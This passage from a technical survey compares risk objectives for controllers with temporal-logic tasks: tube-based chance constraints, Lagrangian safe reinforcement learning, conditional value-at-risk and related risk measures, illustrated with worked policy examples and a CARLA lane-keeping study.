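They then shrink every predicate's safe set by the tube's radius. If the radius is 0.2 m, a circular goal with a radius of 0.3 m shrinks to 0.1 m, and an obstacle with a radius of 0.3 m grows to 0.5 m. A deterministic planner searches for the optimal nominal run that satisfies the formula with these altered regions. Any real run inside the tube then satisfies the original formula. This also works for nested formulas, because "and", "or" and the temporal operators all preserve the property. The tube uses the entire risk budget, so the budget doesn't have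 to be divided among the parts of the formula.

Everything depends on keeping the tube narrow. After an initial period of growth, its radius is roughly proportional to

σ/√(2|c|) · √(a·n + b·log(2T/(δ·Δt)))

where σ is the size of the noise, |c| the rate at which feedback shrinks deviations, n the number of state variables and T the length of the task. The constants a and b come from the proof, as does Δt, the length of the short intervals into which the proof divides the run. The proof applies a union bound to these intervals, but the number of intervals appears only inside a logarithm and doesn't depend on how often the planner checks the formula.

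Because of the logarithm, a much smaller risk budget also requires only a slightly wider tube. For a system with four state variables, an eight-second task and intervals of a tenth of a second, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 widens the tube by only about 15%. Feedback has a larger effect on the width. Without it, deviations accumulate, and the tube can become so wide that the shrunken goal is empty.

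This is circular because planning requires the tube's width, the width depends on the feedback controller, and the controller depends on the plan. One solution is to guess a width, plan, compute the actual width, and repeat until the guess is large enough. The other is to fix the rate of correction in advance, which avoids the circularity but gives a more conservative tube.

Ma and colleagues tested the method with δ = 0.001 on four simulated systems, running each one 10,000 times. The tasks involved reaching goals, sometimes in a set order, while avoiding obstacles. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula.

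| System | Same method without shrinking | Replanning without a chance constraint | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass with controlled acceleration | 0.2% | 21.8% | 100% |
| Car with limited turning | 2.6% | 22.4% | 100% |
| Aircraft in a vertical plane | 34.6% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Quadrotor | 50.0% | 77.6% | 100% |

The low figures without shrinking are expected from a planner that minimizes cost. The lowest-cost path cuts corners around obstacles and barely enters its goals, so a small disturbance is enough to push it into an obstacle or out of a goal. Replanning helped on three of the four systems but not on the aircraft. The replanning baseline uses the shrinking horizon of Farahani and colleagues but leaves out their chance constraint, so the result is not evidence about their full method.

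A comparison with the union bound covers only the width of the safety margin, on a linear system. The margins of two older methods grew with the number of time steps, while the tube's width stayed the same. This is an advantage, but one of the older methods used no feedback during the plan, so part of its margin's growth comes from accumulating noise rather than from how it splits the risk budget.

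A four-legged robot also completed each of two navigation tasks in all 50 attempts. The planner modeled the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle and treated the difference between their motions as noise, whose size the researchers estimated from simulated walking. The formal guarantee applies to that noise model, and 50 successes are far too few to confirm a failure rate of one in a thousand.

A budget of 0.001 would have permitted about 40 failures in the 40,000 simulated runs, but none occurred. The method is therefore safer than required, and its cost is probably higher than necessary. It also minimizes the cost of the noise-free run, not the expected cost, so it doesn't search for the lowest-cost policy that only just meets the constraint.

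### Learning with a price on failure

Planning methods like these need a model of the system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) poses the problem of improving a learned controller's performance while keeping a probabilistic guarantee on an STL task.

The usual approach is to put a price on failure and adjust it during training. If *v* is a policy's violation probability, the learner maximizes

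E[R] − λ·(v − δ)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price. After each batch of runs, the algorithm raises λ if the share of failed runs is above δ and lowers it if the share is below δ, but never takes it below zero. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary learning problem in which each failed run costs λ.

Policies A and B from the earlier comparison show how λ affects which policy is learned. A has an expected robustness of 1.7 and fails on 10% of runs, while B has 0.494 and fails on 1%. With R = ρ, the objective is 1.7 − 0.1λ for A and 0.494 − 0.01λ for B, leaving out the δ term, which is the same for both. The two are equal at λ = 13.4. The learner selects A when λ is below this value and B when it is above.

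With δ = 0.05, λ never settles if A and B are the only policies available. While the learner uses A, it fails too often and λ rises. Once λ passes 13.4, the learner switches to B and fails less often than the constraint allows, so λ falls again. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment therefore gives either a policy that violates the constraint or one that is more cautious than necessary.

Algorithms that penalize constraint violations are built for constrained Markov decision processes, which limit an expected sum of costs. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, object that this limits the expected discounted cost, while many applications need a bound on the probability that a run violates a safety rule.

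The two are equal if every violated run costs exactly 1, every other run costs 0 and there is no discounting. The learner must also have enough memory to know whether the run has violated the formula. Two common shortcuts break this equality:

- **A cost of 1 for every violating step.** Like the 2016 probability reward, this counts violating steps instead of failed runs. If failed runs spend ten steps outside the lane, a limit of 0.05 permits only 0.5% of runs to fail. This is safe but stricter than the designer intended.
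- **Discounting.** Late violations cost less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 0.05 lets 13.7% of runs fail at step 100, so the constraint no longer guarantees what it seems to.

If all runs have the same length, the designer can avoid the second problem by applying the cost at the end of each run and scaling the limit by the same discount.

Even with the right cost, the learned policy may violate the constraint if training falls short, and the learner may violate it many times during training. Cloete and colleagues instead start from a safe policy whose violation probability has been bounded using test runs. If the new policy never makes an action more than α times as likely as the safe policy does, its violation probability over T steps is at most α^T times that of the safe policy.

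This bound holds before anyone runs the new policy, but it grows quickly. If the safe policy fails on at most 1% of runs and a run has 100 steps, α = 1.01 gives a bound of 2.7%. With α = 1.05, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend it for short tasks.

### Spending the whole budget

The failure penalty for A and B never converges because the best solution is a mixture of the two. Suppose the controller chooses randomly before each run, picking A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9. Its satisfaction probability is 4/9 × 0.90 + 5/9 × 0.99 = 0.95, which exactly meets the requirement. Its expected robustness is 4/9 × 1.7 + 5/9 × 0.494 = 1.03, more than twice B's.

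B alone fails on 1% of runs, and the mixture fails on 5%. Whenever allowing more failures improves the objective, the optimal policy fails as often as the constraint permits, even though the designer may have thought of 5% only as an upper limit.

The mixture also meets the requirement only on average. A passenger whose car happens to use A has a 10% chance of leaving the lane, twice the 5% limit. If the designer wants every passenger to have at least a 95% chance of staying in the lane, the controller can't use A, and B is the best of the three policies.

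Like satisfaction probability, the constraint doesn't depend on how bad the failures are. If A missed by 10 m instead of 1 m when it failed, its expected robustness would drop to 0.8, but the best mixture would still use A on 44% of runs, for an average of 0.63. Here the objective at least depends on the depth of failure. If the objective is energy or travel time, a 10 m failure is penalized no more than a 10 cm one.

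The optimal policy under a chance constraint may even include avoidable failures. Suppose a delivery robot can complete every run, using 10 kJ on calm days and 50 kJ on the windiest 5% of days, for an average of 12 kJ. If it has to succeed on only 95% of runs, it can stay parked on the windy days and lower the average to 9.5 kJ. This policy uses the least energy of any that meets the constraint, but all the failed deliveries are to people who order in bad weather.

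Safaoui and colleagues make a related criticism, that chance constraints measure risk in a way that can lead to undesirable decisions. One remedy is to constrain the average of the worst runs instead, which is more cautious. Another is to set separate probability limits for serious and minor failures, for example 0.001 for collisions and 0.05 for late deliveries. This would still allow the parked robot, but the allowance for late deliveries could no longer be used to permit more collisions.

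### When no policy qualifies

A chance constraint may have no solution. If the best possible policy succeeds on 93% of runs, no policy can meet a 95% requirement. A planner returns no plan, while a learner keeps increasing the penalty for failure until it outweighs the original objective. The learner ends up maximizing satisfaction probability, with all the difficulties of rare rewards. This looks the same as a learner that needs more training, so it helps to estimate the highest achievable satisfaction probability before choosing δ.

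The approximation can have no solution even when the original problem has one. Suppose the car's position has a standard deviation of 0.75 m. Even in the centre of the lane, the car is only 3 standard deviations from each edge, less than the 3.09 that the union bound requires. If its errors are perfectly correlated across the 50 steps, it leaves the lane on just 0.27% of runs, far below the 5% budget. If they are independent, it leaves on about 13% of runs, so the rejection is correct.

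Replanning adds another difficulty because the constraint applies again after every observation. Once a car has left its lane, the probability that it always stays in the lane is zero, so no plan can meet the requirement. Any run that fails before the last step therefore reaches a point where the planner has no solution. Farahani and colleagues suggest repeating the previous action and trying again at the next step, but their guarantee assumes a solution at every step, so it doesn't cover these runs.

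*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) provides a safer fallback. Before the run, the method divides the state space into cells and computes a set of permitted actions for each. Any policy that stays within these sets satisfies the task with at least the required probability. During the run, a planner picks the lowest-cost permitted action. If the planner finds no solution, any permitted action preserves the guarantee, which doesn't depend on the planner. The paper reports lower costs than with a single precomputed policy, but a slightly weaker guarantee. The experiments cover reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. More complex formulas need extra memory.

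### Choosing δ

A risk budget δ is hard to interpret without the length and number of runs. If a controller leaves its lane on 5% of ten-minute drives, and the drives are independent, it will leave its lane at least once in 26% of hours of driving. A fleet that makes 1,000 such drives a day will have 50 failures a day on average. It is easier to choose a tolerable number of failures first and calculate δ from that. For example, one failure a year at ten drives a day gives a δ of about 0.0003.

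The multiplier measures how much expected robustness falls as the required satisfaction probability rises. Between A's 90% and B's 99%, the multiplier is 13.4, so each extra percentage point lowers expected robustness by 0.134. Above 99%, the only way to raise the probability is to mix in policy C, and each percentage point then lowers expected robustness by 1.17, almost nine times as much.

Only C meets a requirement of 99.5%. A designer who tightened the constraint from 99% to 99.5% to improve safety would replace a controller that rarely leaves its lane, and then by 10 cm, with one that leaves it half as often but ends up 20 m away.

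## Scoring the worst runs with conditional value-at-risk

A tighter chance constraint led the designer to policy C because it limits only how often runs fail, not how badly. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average ρ over the worst fraction α of runs, depends on both. A policy can raise its CVaR by failing less often, by failing less badly, or by increasing the margin of its narrowest successes if they fall within that fraction, but not by adding margin to its best runs.

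### An average with a cap on the good runs

The definition requires sorting the runs to find the worst ones, which is awkward while a planner or learner is still changing the policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that avoids the sorting. They wrote it for financial losses. For robustness, it becomes

CVaR_α(ρ) = max over c of { c − E[max(c − ρ, 0)]/α }

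Here c is a trial threshold, and max(c − ρ, 0) is the amount by which a run falls short of it. Raising c slightly raises the first term by the same amount, but it also increases the shortfall of every run below c. The formula's value increases as long as the share of runs below c is less than α. The best c is therefore the value-at-risk (VaR), where the formula equals the average ρ over the worst share α of runs.

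Suppose ten lane-keeping drives score −0.8, −0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. With α = 20%, the worst share is the first two drives, which average −0.5. The formula gives the same answer:

| Threshold c | Average shortfall | c − shortfall/0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| −0.2 | 0.06 | **−0.5** |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | **−0.5** |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.6 |

Any c between −0.2 and 0.3 reaches the maximum. If α is 25%, the worst share is two and a half drives, so the third drive counts for half and the CVaR is (−0.8 − 0.2 + 0.15)/2.5 = −0.34. The formula with c = 0.3 gives the same number. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended CVaR to cases like this, where a single run straddles the boundary of the worst share.

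For a fixed c, subtracting a run's shortfall from c gives the smaller of ρ and c, so the policy that maximizes the formula is the one with the highest average ρ after capping every score at c. Maximizing CVaR is therefore a form of the capped average from the discussion of expected robustness, in which the designer chooses α and the cap is computed by the optimization.

### What a CVaR of zero guarantees

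If the CVaR at share α is at least 0, then the satisfaction probability is at least 1 − α. To prove this, suppose more than a share α of runs failed. The worst share α would then consist entirely of failed runs. Each has a negative ρ, so their average, which is the CVaR, would be negative.

A policy can have a high satisfaction probability and still have a negative CVaR. Policy C satisfies the task on 99.5% of runs, but its CVaR at α = 10% is −0.99 because a few runs end 20 m off the road.

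The formula shows why the CVaR condition is stricter. Dividing by c, when c is positive, turns "CVaR is at least 0" into

E[max(1 − ρ/c, 0)] ≤ α for some c

A chance constraint has the same form, except that each failed run counts as 1 and each successful run as 0. Under CVaR, a run with ρ = 0 counts as 1, a run with ρ = −c counts as 2, and a run with ρ = c/2 counts as one half even though it succeeds. Since every run counts for at least as much as it does under the chance constraint, meeting the CVaR condition guarantees that the chance constraint is met.

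For normally distributed robustness, the gap is moderate. A chance constraint with δ = 0.05 requires the mean of ρ to be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Requiring a CVaR of at least 0 at α = 5% instead raises this to 2.06 standard deviations, which corresponds to a satisfaction probability of about 98%.

The difference is larger for the mixture of policies A and B from the previous section. With δ = 0.05, the chance constraint let the controller use A for 44% of its runs. If the designer instead requires a CVaR of at least 0 at α = 5%, the controller can use A for only 13% of runs. It then fails on 2.2% of runs, and its expected robustness is 0.65 instead of 1.03. If A missed by 10 m instead of 1 m, its share would drop to 1.8%, but it would stay at 44% under the chance constraint.

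The CVaR condition also rules out the delivery robot that stays parked on the windiest 5% of days, because at α = 5% the robot's CVaR on the delivery task is its average score on those days.

### A policy that fails more often can score higher

A CVaR constraint implies a chance constraint, but CVaR and satisfaction probability can rank policies in opposite orders. For example, policy D leaves its lane by 20 cm on 10% of drives, and policy E leaves it by 6 m on 2% of drives. Both score 1 on all other drives.

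| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Expected robustness | VaR at α = 5% | CVaR at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: −0.2 on 10% of runs | 0.90 | **0.88** | −0.2 | **−0.2** |
| E: −6 on 2% of runs | **0.98** | 0.86 | **1** | −0.4 |

The worst tenth of D's runs are all failures, so its CVaR is −0.2. The worst tenth of E's runs includes all its failures and some successes, so its CVaR is (0.02 × (−6) + 0.08 × 1)/0.1 = −0.4. D therefore ranks above E under CVaR, although it fails five times as often. If E's failures were less than 5 m deep, E would rank first.

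Whether D is the better controller depends on the damage, which ρ doesn't measure. If leaving the lane by 20 cm is as dangerous as leaving it by 6 m, E is safer and CVaR ranks the two controllers in the wrong order.

A designer can correct for this before averaging. Lindemann and colleagues allow an increasing cost function that converts robustness into money, so that the score reflects how severe an event is. If every excursion of a metre or more is equally bad, E's failures can be scored as −1, which raises its CVaR to 0.6, well above D's −0.2.

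### Value-at-risk, entropic risk and the worst case

VaR, entropic risk and the worst case also emphasize bad runs. To compare such measures, *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) proposes six properties that a sensible one should have. Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and ask how the deposit should depend on those costs. In the table, "cost" means −ρ, and "risk" means the size of the deposit.

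| Property | VaR | CVaR | Entropic risk | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cost on every run never lowers the risk | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adding a fixed cost adds the same amount to the risk | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Doubling every cost doubles the risk | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks | no | yes | no | yes |
| If two costs always rise and fall together, their risks add up exactly | yes | yes | no | yes |
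| The risk depends only on the distribution of costs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The plain average also has all six properties. It equals CVaR at α = 100%, and CVaR approaches the worst case as α goes to zero.

Maximizing **VaR** raises the score that all but a share α of runs exceed. E has a VaR of 1 at α = 5%, and that would not change if its failures were 600 m deep. VaR also lacks the fourth property. Suppose each of two robots independently causes €100 of damage on 4% of days. At α = 5%, each has a VaR of zero, but at least one of them causes damage on 7.8% of days, so the VaR of the pair is €100. Each robot's CVaR is €80, and the CVaR of the pair is €103, less than the sum of €160. Majumdar and Pavone note that banking supervisors replaced VaR with CVaR for market risk in 2014.

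This property matters more when a designer adds up costs across a fleet than it does inside an STL formula, which takes the minimum of its margins instead of adding them.

**Entropic risk** gives every run some weight, and worse runs exponentially more. On the scale of ρ, the score is

−(1/θ) · log E[e^(−θρ)]

with θ > 0. For small θ, this is roughly the mean of ρ minus θ/2 times its variance, and for very large θ it approaches the worst run. *Risk-Aware Control of Systems with Quasi-Cone-Bounded Nonlinearities* (2026) describes the underlying idea, averaging an exponential of the cost, as an early approach to risk-aware control. The 2016 robustness reward for "always" tasks belongs to this family by accident.

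With θ = 1, policy A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.49. With θ = 2, A drops to 0.14 while B stays at 0.49. Because entropic risk lacks the scaling property, θ has units. A designer who keeps θ = 1 but switches from metres to centimetres is in effect using θ = 100 per metre. At that value, entropic risk is close to the worst case, and B moves ahead of A. The same switch multiplies CVaR by 100 for both policies, so their ranking stays the same.

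**The worst-case score** depends only on the worst possible run, however unlikely that run is. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car that must never crash would stay in the garage. If the formula also requires the car to reach a destination, staying in the garage violates the formula too.

### Measuring risk before or after the logic

A designer can apply CVaR to the whole formula or to its individual predicates. In *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022) compute the whole formula's ρ for each run and then measure the risk of the resulting distribution. Safaoui and colleagues measure the risk of each predicate at each moment, then combine these risks using the same minima and maxima that STL uses for margins.

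The results can differ in either direction. Suppose a robot has two margins, *x* and *y*, each equal to −0.5 on 10% of runs and 1 on the rest. At α = 20%, each has a CVaR of (−0.05 + 0.1)/0.2 = 0.25.

| When the margins fail | Formula | CVaR of the whole formula | CVaRs of the predicates, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| On different runs | *x* and *y* positive | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| On different runs | *x* or *y* positive | 1 | 0.25 |
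| On the same runs | *x* and *y* positive | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| On the same runs | *x* or *y* positive | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the failures fall on different runs, 20% of runs violate the "and" formula and none violate the "or" formula. The per-predicate score is 0.25 in every case, because it doesn't depend on how often the failures fall on the same run.

The direction of the error follows from the first property in the earlier table. The minimum of several margins is never greater than any one of them, so its CVaR is never greater than the smallest of their separate CVaRs. The per-predicate score is therefore exact or too optimistic for formulas that use only "and" and "always", and exact or too pessimistic for those that use only "or" and "eventually". For formulas that mix the two kinds, it can be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

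A positive per-predicate CVaR therefore guarantees nothing about complete runs of an "always" task, although a positive CVaR of the whole formula does give a guarantee, by the proof above.

Per-predicate risk is popular because it is easy to plan with. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot that must estimate its own position from noisy sensors. The robot's belief about its position is a normal distribution, and each predicate's score is the VaR of its margin, which equals the margin's mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. The planner replaces the ordinary margins with these scores and looks for the movements that maximize the robustness of the whole formula.

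Where the sensors work better in some places than in others, the robot can raise its score by reducing the standard deviation. In simulations, it detoured to places with good measurements, although its objective did not explicitly reward exploring. Earlier methods followed gradients and could get stuck at a poor plan or miss a feasible one. Han and colleagues describe the belief by the inverse of its covariance, which makes the problem convex once the planner has fixed the yes-or-no choices in the formula. A standard solver can then find the best plan. The method assumes that every future measurement will equal its predicted value, so the plan doesn't account for measurements that differ from their predictions.

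For normally distributed margins, the choice between VaR and CVaR hardly matters, because the CVaR at 5% equals the VaR at about 2%. It matters more for the robustness of a whole run, whose distribution is often skewed or split into separate groups.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) measures risk for each requirement, a level between the predicate and the complete task. Each requirement has its own violation measure, risk measure and threshold, and only risk above the threshold counts. A designer could use the CVaR of impact energy for collisions and the average violation for comfort, with collisions taking priority. Treating the requirements separately avoids shadowing and the need to compare metres with metres per second. The method compares candidate trajectories and doesn't train a policy.

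### Learning from the worst runs

The most direct way to train on CVaR is to run the current policy many times, keep the worst share α of runs, and adjust the policy to make those runs less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor developed an estimator for this in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2015). With N runs and an estimated VaR of *v*, the gradient is approximately

(1/(αN)) · Σ (ρᵢ − v) · ∇log πᵢ

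where the sum covers only the worst runs and πᵢ is the probability that the policy takes the actions in run *i*. The factor ρᵢ − *v* is never positive, so each update makes the actions of the worst runs less likely, and those of the deepest failures most of all.

Scoring only the worst runs discards most of the data. At α = 5%, a batch of 200 runs leaves 10 for the update, so a designer who wants 200 useful runs needs 4,000.

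The update also ignores successful runs, because they fall outside the worst share. Even if the policy happens to find a much better way to do the task, training can reinforce it only indirectly, by discouraging the behavior in the worst runs.

Finally, the gradient can vanish while the policy is still poor. Policy A fails on 10% of runs, always with a score of −1. At α = 5%, its CVaR is −1, and it would still be −1 if A failed on only 6% of runs. Every run in the worst 5% has ρᵢ = *v*, so the update is zero. At α = 20%, reducing the failure rate from 10% to 9% raises the CVaR from 0.5 to 0.65. A sensible precaution is to start training with a large α and lower it as failures become rarer.

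Capping scores instead of discarding runs can ease the first two problems. For a fixed c, the learner maximizes the average of ρ capped at c, so any algorithm that maximizes expected robustness will work, and every run contributes. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites a policy-gradient method named for this idea, return capping. The cap has to be the VaR of the best policy, which isn't available in advance. If the learner uses the VaR of its current policy instead, it can get stuck. With A's VaR of −1 as the cap, A and B both score −1, so the learner gets no signal to switch to B, even though B scores higher than A when the cap is 0.5.

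Distributional reinforcement learning is another way to use all the runs. A standard learner estimates the average outcome of each action, while a distributional one estimates the whole distribution and can compute the CVaR from its lower end. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) tests this in a small grid with a safe exit and a risky one. The cells around the risky exit give a reward of −2 half the time, but that exit is better on average. An agent that maximizes the average takes the risky exit, while one that maximizes CVaR at a small enough α takes the safe one. As α increased, the trained agent took the risky exit more often.

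### When the best action depends on the past

Choosing the action with the best CVaR at each step doesn't generally maximize the CVaR of the whole run. Suppose 10% of days are windy, and the robot always scores 1 on calm days. On windy days, it can drive carefully and score −0.2, or drive boldly and score 1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2.

| Windy-day choice | CVaR at α = 10%, before the weather is known | CVaR at α = 10%, once it is windy |
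|---|---|---|
| Careful | −0.2 | **−0.2** |
| Bold | **0.4** | −2 |

Before the day starts, the best plan is to drive boldly if it turns out windy. Under that plan, only 2% of all runs score −2, and the other 8% that make up the worst tenth score 1. Once the wind is blowing, the worst tenth of the possible bold runs all score −2, so careful driving looks better. A controller that recomputes CVaR along the way therefore abandons the plan that was best at the start, which researchers call time inconsistency. Expected robustness and satisfaction probability don't have this problem, because the average over all runs is a weighted average of the calm-day and windy-day averages.

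One remedy is to fix the cap c at the start and never recompute it. The controller then maximizes an ordinary average, but it must track how well the run has gone so far, which in problems where rewards add up is the running total. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds a similar quantity, called the stock, to the state.

For an "always" task, the controller needs to know the lowest margin so far, because the better choice can depend on it even when the car is in the same place at the same time. Suppose the cap is 0.5 and the controller has two options for the rest of the drive. The careful option has a margin of 0.3, and the bold one has a margin of 1 on 90% of runs and −0.2 on the rest. If the lowest margin so far is 0.6, the bold option has the higher capped average, 0.43 against 0.3. If the lowest margin so far is 0.3, the final score can't exceed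 0.3, so the bold option averages 0.25 and the careful option is better.

This memory adds little storage for STL learners, since a learner that maximizes expected robustness also has to store the lowest margin. Chapman, Fauss and Smith study the CVaR of a maximum cost, and an "always" task has this form when −ρ is the cost. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), a survey of risk-averse control, cites their work.

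The other remedy is to apply CVaR afresh at every step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) writes the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted CVaR of the next state's value:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[V(s′)]

This makes plans consistent, but it changes the objective and can make the controller extremely cautious. If a gust has a 10% chance at each step, then at α = 10% the controller plans as if a gust came at every step, even though ten gusts in a row happen on only one run in ten billion. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (Yu and Shen, 2023) reduces this caution by using a weighted mix of the average and CVaR at each step. Its learner reduced the variance of the results, but the paper tests it on only two simple problems.

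The stepwise rule also sums rewards, so it doesn't apply directly to a robustness score that is a minimum over the run. The state would have to include the lowest margin so far, and the learner would have to receive its reward at the end of the run.

### Few controllers train on the tail of robustness

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a policy on the CVaR of a whole formula's robustness. The individual parts exist, but researchers have mostly tested them separately.

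*Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) still trains its networks on the average ρ over sampled cases, plus a penalty for control effort. Replacing that average with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula would take a small code change, but the networks would then learn from fewer cases.

Reinforcement-learning researchers apply CVaR to other quantities. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximizes reward while limiting the CVaR of a discounted sum of costs. This sum grows with the length of a violation, unlike ρ for an "always" task. The controller in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses the CVaR of a safety margin, which is closer to a single STL predicate than to a whole formula. According to the paper, the standard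 definition of CVaR is unsuitable for control because it doesn't extend naturally to multistage problems.

The closest evidence that designing a controller for CVaR helps comes from spacecraft. In *Robust H∞ control under stochastic requirements*, Kassarian, Sanfedino and colleagues (2025) designed a controller that points a flexible satellite with 43 uncertain mechanical properties. The usual method minimizes the worst case over all possible values of these properties, even if the worst combination is extremely unlikely. They instead minimized the CVaR of the control effort caused by sensor noise and put CVaR limits on two other requirements. This significantly improved overall performance but gave worse results in very rare cases. They used CVaR only for performance and still required the satellite to be stable for every possible combination.

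That division of labour would suit many STL tasks. But their performance measures describe the response of a linear system whose uncertain properties stay fixed during each run. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether a learner can handle rare failures, long tasks and random disturbances.

*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (2022) gives a simpler way to design risk-aware controllers that could also work for STL. It estimates risk from samples and searches for a solution that beats a large fraction of the alternatives. With plain random search, the best of 300 controllers has a 95% chance of being in the top 1%, if the designer can rank them accurately. This requires no gradients, but the top 1% of random neural networks may all drive badly.

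### Choosing α

The level α can decide which policy wins, as the three policies from earlier show.

| α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | **−0.1** | −10.0 |
| 5% | −1 | **0.38** | −1.99 |
| 10% | −1 | **0.44** | −0.99 |
| 20% | **0.50** | 0.47 | −0.49 |
| 100% | **1.7** | 0.494 | −0.09 |

B scores higher up to about α = 19.6%, and A scores higher above that. At α = 20%, half of the worst 20% of A's runs are comfortable successes, which outweigh its failures. An α well above the failure rate therefore has the same problem as expected robustness, where wide margins offset failures.

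A small α makes CVaR harder to estimate reliably. With 1,000 runs and α = 1%, the estimate uses only ten runs, so a single extreme one can change it a lot. If C is tested on 100 drives, there is a 61% chance that none of them goes off the road. In that case, C's estimated CVaR at α = 10% would be 0.01 instead of −0.99.

Policies may also differ only in a share of bad runs smaller than α. When Lindemann, Matni and Pappas compared the delivery robot's routes by VaR, three routes tied at α = 10%, 7.5% and 5%, and differed only at 2.5%. These routes differ only in a small share of bad runs, which VaR misses until α is small enough. CVaR includes those runs at every α, although a large α dilutes them.

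A designer with a risk budget δ can start with α = δ, since a CVaR of at least 0 then guarantees the required satisfaction probability. The designer can also compute CVaR at several levels from the same runs. D has a higher CVaR than E at every α from 0 to 100%, so anyone who accepts ρ as the measure of severity can choose D without first choosing α.

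## Ranking trained controllers by each objective

Policies A to E have only two possible scores each, chosen so that the objectives would rank the policies differently. The objectives can also rank trained neural networks differently. Lindemann and colleagues ran four lane-keeping networks 1,000 times each in CARLA, a driving simulator, and scored every run on five STL tasks. On the main task, the controller with the highest average robustness left the lane more than five times as often as the controller with the second-highest.

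### Four networks on a double left turn

A network steers the car through a double left turn at 20 km/h. Each run starts up to 1 m off the path and up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) off its direction, and random errors of up to 0.1 radians disturb the steering.

All four networks learned from the same expert, a conventional controller built into CARLA. Two are imitation learners, which copy the expert's steering. The other two steer to keep a learned barrier function positive. This function is computed from the car's state and is positive where the car is safe. One network of each type receives the car's full state. The second imitation learner receives only part of it, and the second barrier controller uses dashboard camera images to estimate the car's distance from the path.

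The two networks with limited information stayed within 2.25 m of the path on only 0.5% and 36.4% of runs, and they rank in the last two places on this task under every objective. The table compares the two networks that receive the full state, with the imitation learner first in each pair. The averages follow from the confidence bounds that Lindemann and colleagues publish. The VaR figures are lower bounds at 99% confidence.

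| Task | Runs satisfied | Average ρ | VaR at α = 15%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always within 2.25 m of the path | 97.5% / 86.3% | 0.43 / 0.56 | 0.17 / −0.14 |
| The same, but only after the first 10 s | 97.5% / 100% | 0.43 / 0.99 | 0.17 / 0.94 |
| Within 5 s, get within 1.25 m and stay there for 5 s | 100% / 99.8% | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.16 |
| After 10 s, recover within 5 s from any error above 1.25 m, and stay recovered for 5 s | 70.3% / 97.4% | 0.05 / 0.05 | −0.09 / 0.02 |
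| Turn back towards the path within 2 s of any error above 1.25 m | 100% / 100% | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.47 |

In the first task, the barrier controller ranks better by expected robustness, while the imitation learner ranks better by satisfaction probability and VaR. The barrier controller's higher average comes from its good runs. Without the worst 15% of each controller's runs, the barrier controller averages 0.70 m and the imitation learner 0.49 m. Over the worst 15%, they average −0.29 m and 0.09 m respectively. Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation learner for this task because of the barrier controller's long tail.

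Comparing the two tasks shows when the failures happen. Any run that fails the second task also fails the first, and the imitation learner fails both equally often, so all its failed runs were outside the lane at some point after the first 10 seconds. The barrier controller was never outside the lane after 10 seconds, so it failed only earlier, while still correcting its starting position. Switching from the imitation learner to the barrier controller after 10 seconds might therefore reduce failures, but the barrier controller would take over from positions that these runs may not cover.

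The recovery task is the clearest example of two controllers with equal average robustness but different success rates. Both average about 0.05, but one fails on 30% of runs and the other on 3%.

In the last task, both controllers succeed on every run, so satisfaction probability can't rank one above the other. Their ranking by VaR bound depends on α. The imitation learner has the higher bound at α = 15% and 10%, but at 5% Lindemann and colleagues report 0.13 for it and 0.32 for the barrier controller. These scores are also hard to interpret because the formula for this task compares a distance in metres with an angle in radians.

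### What the comparison leaves open

None of the four networks was trained on any of these objectives. The imitation learners minimized squared steering error relative to the expert, and the barrier controllers learned from the expert's safe driving. The study therefore shows that the objectives rank existing controllers differently, but not what training to maximize expected robustness or CVaR would produce. It also ran the controllers only on the course used for training.

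The ranking by satisfaction probability depends on the 2.25 m limit, which Lindemann and colleagues chose based on the expert's own errors. Expected robustness adds up the chances of success over all limits, so the barrier controller's higher expected robustness means that it must have a higher satisfaction probability than the imitation learner at some tighter limit, as in a narrower lane.

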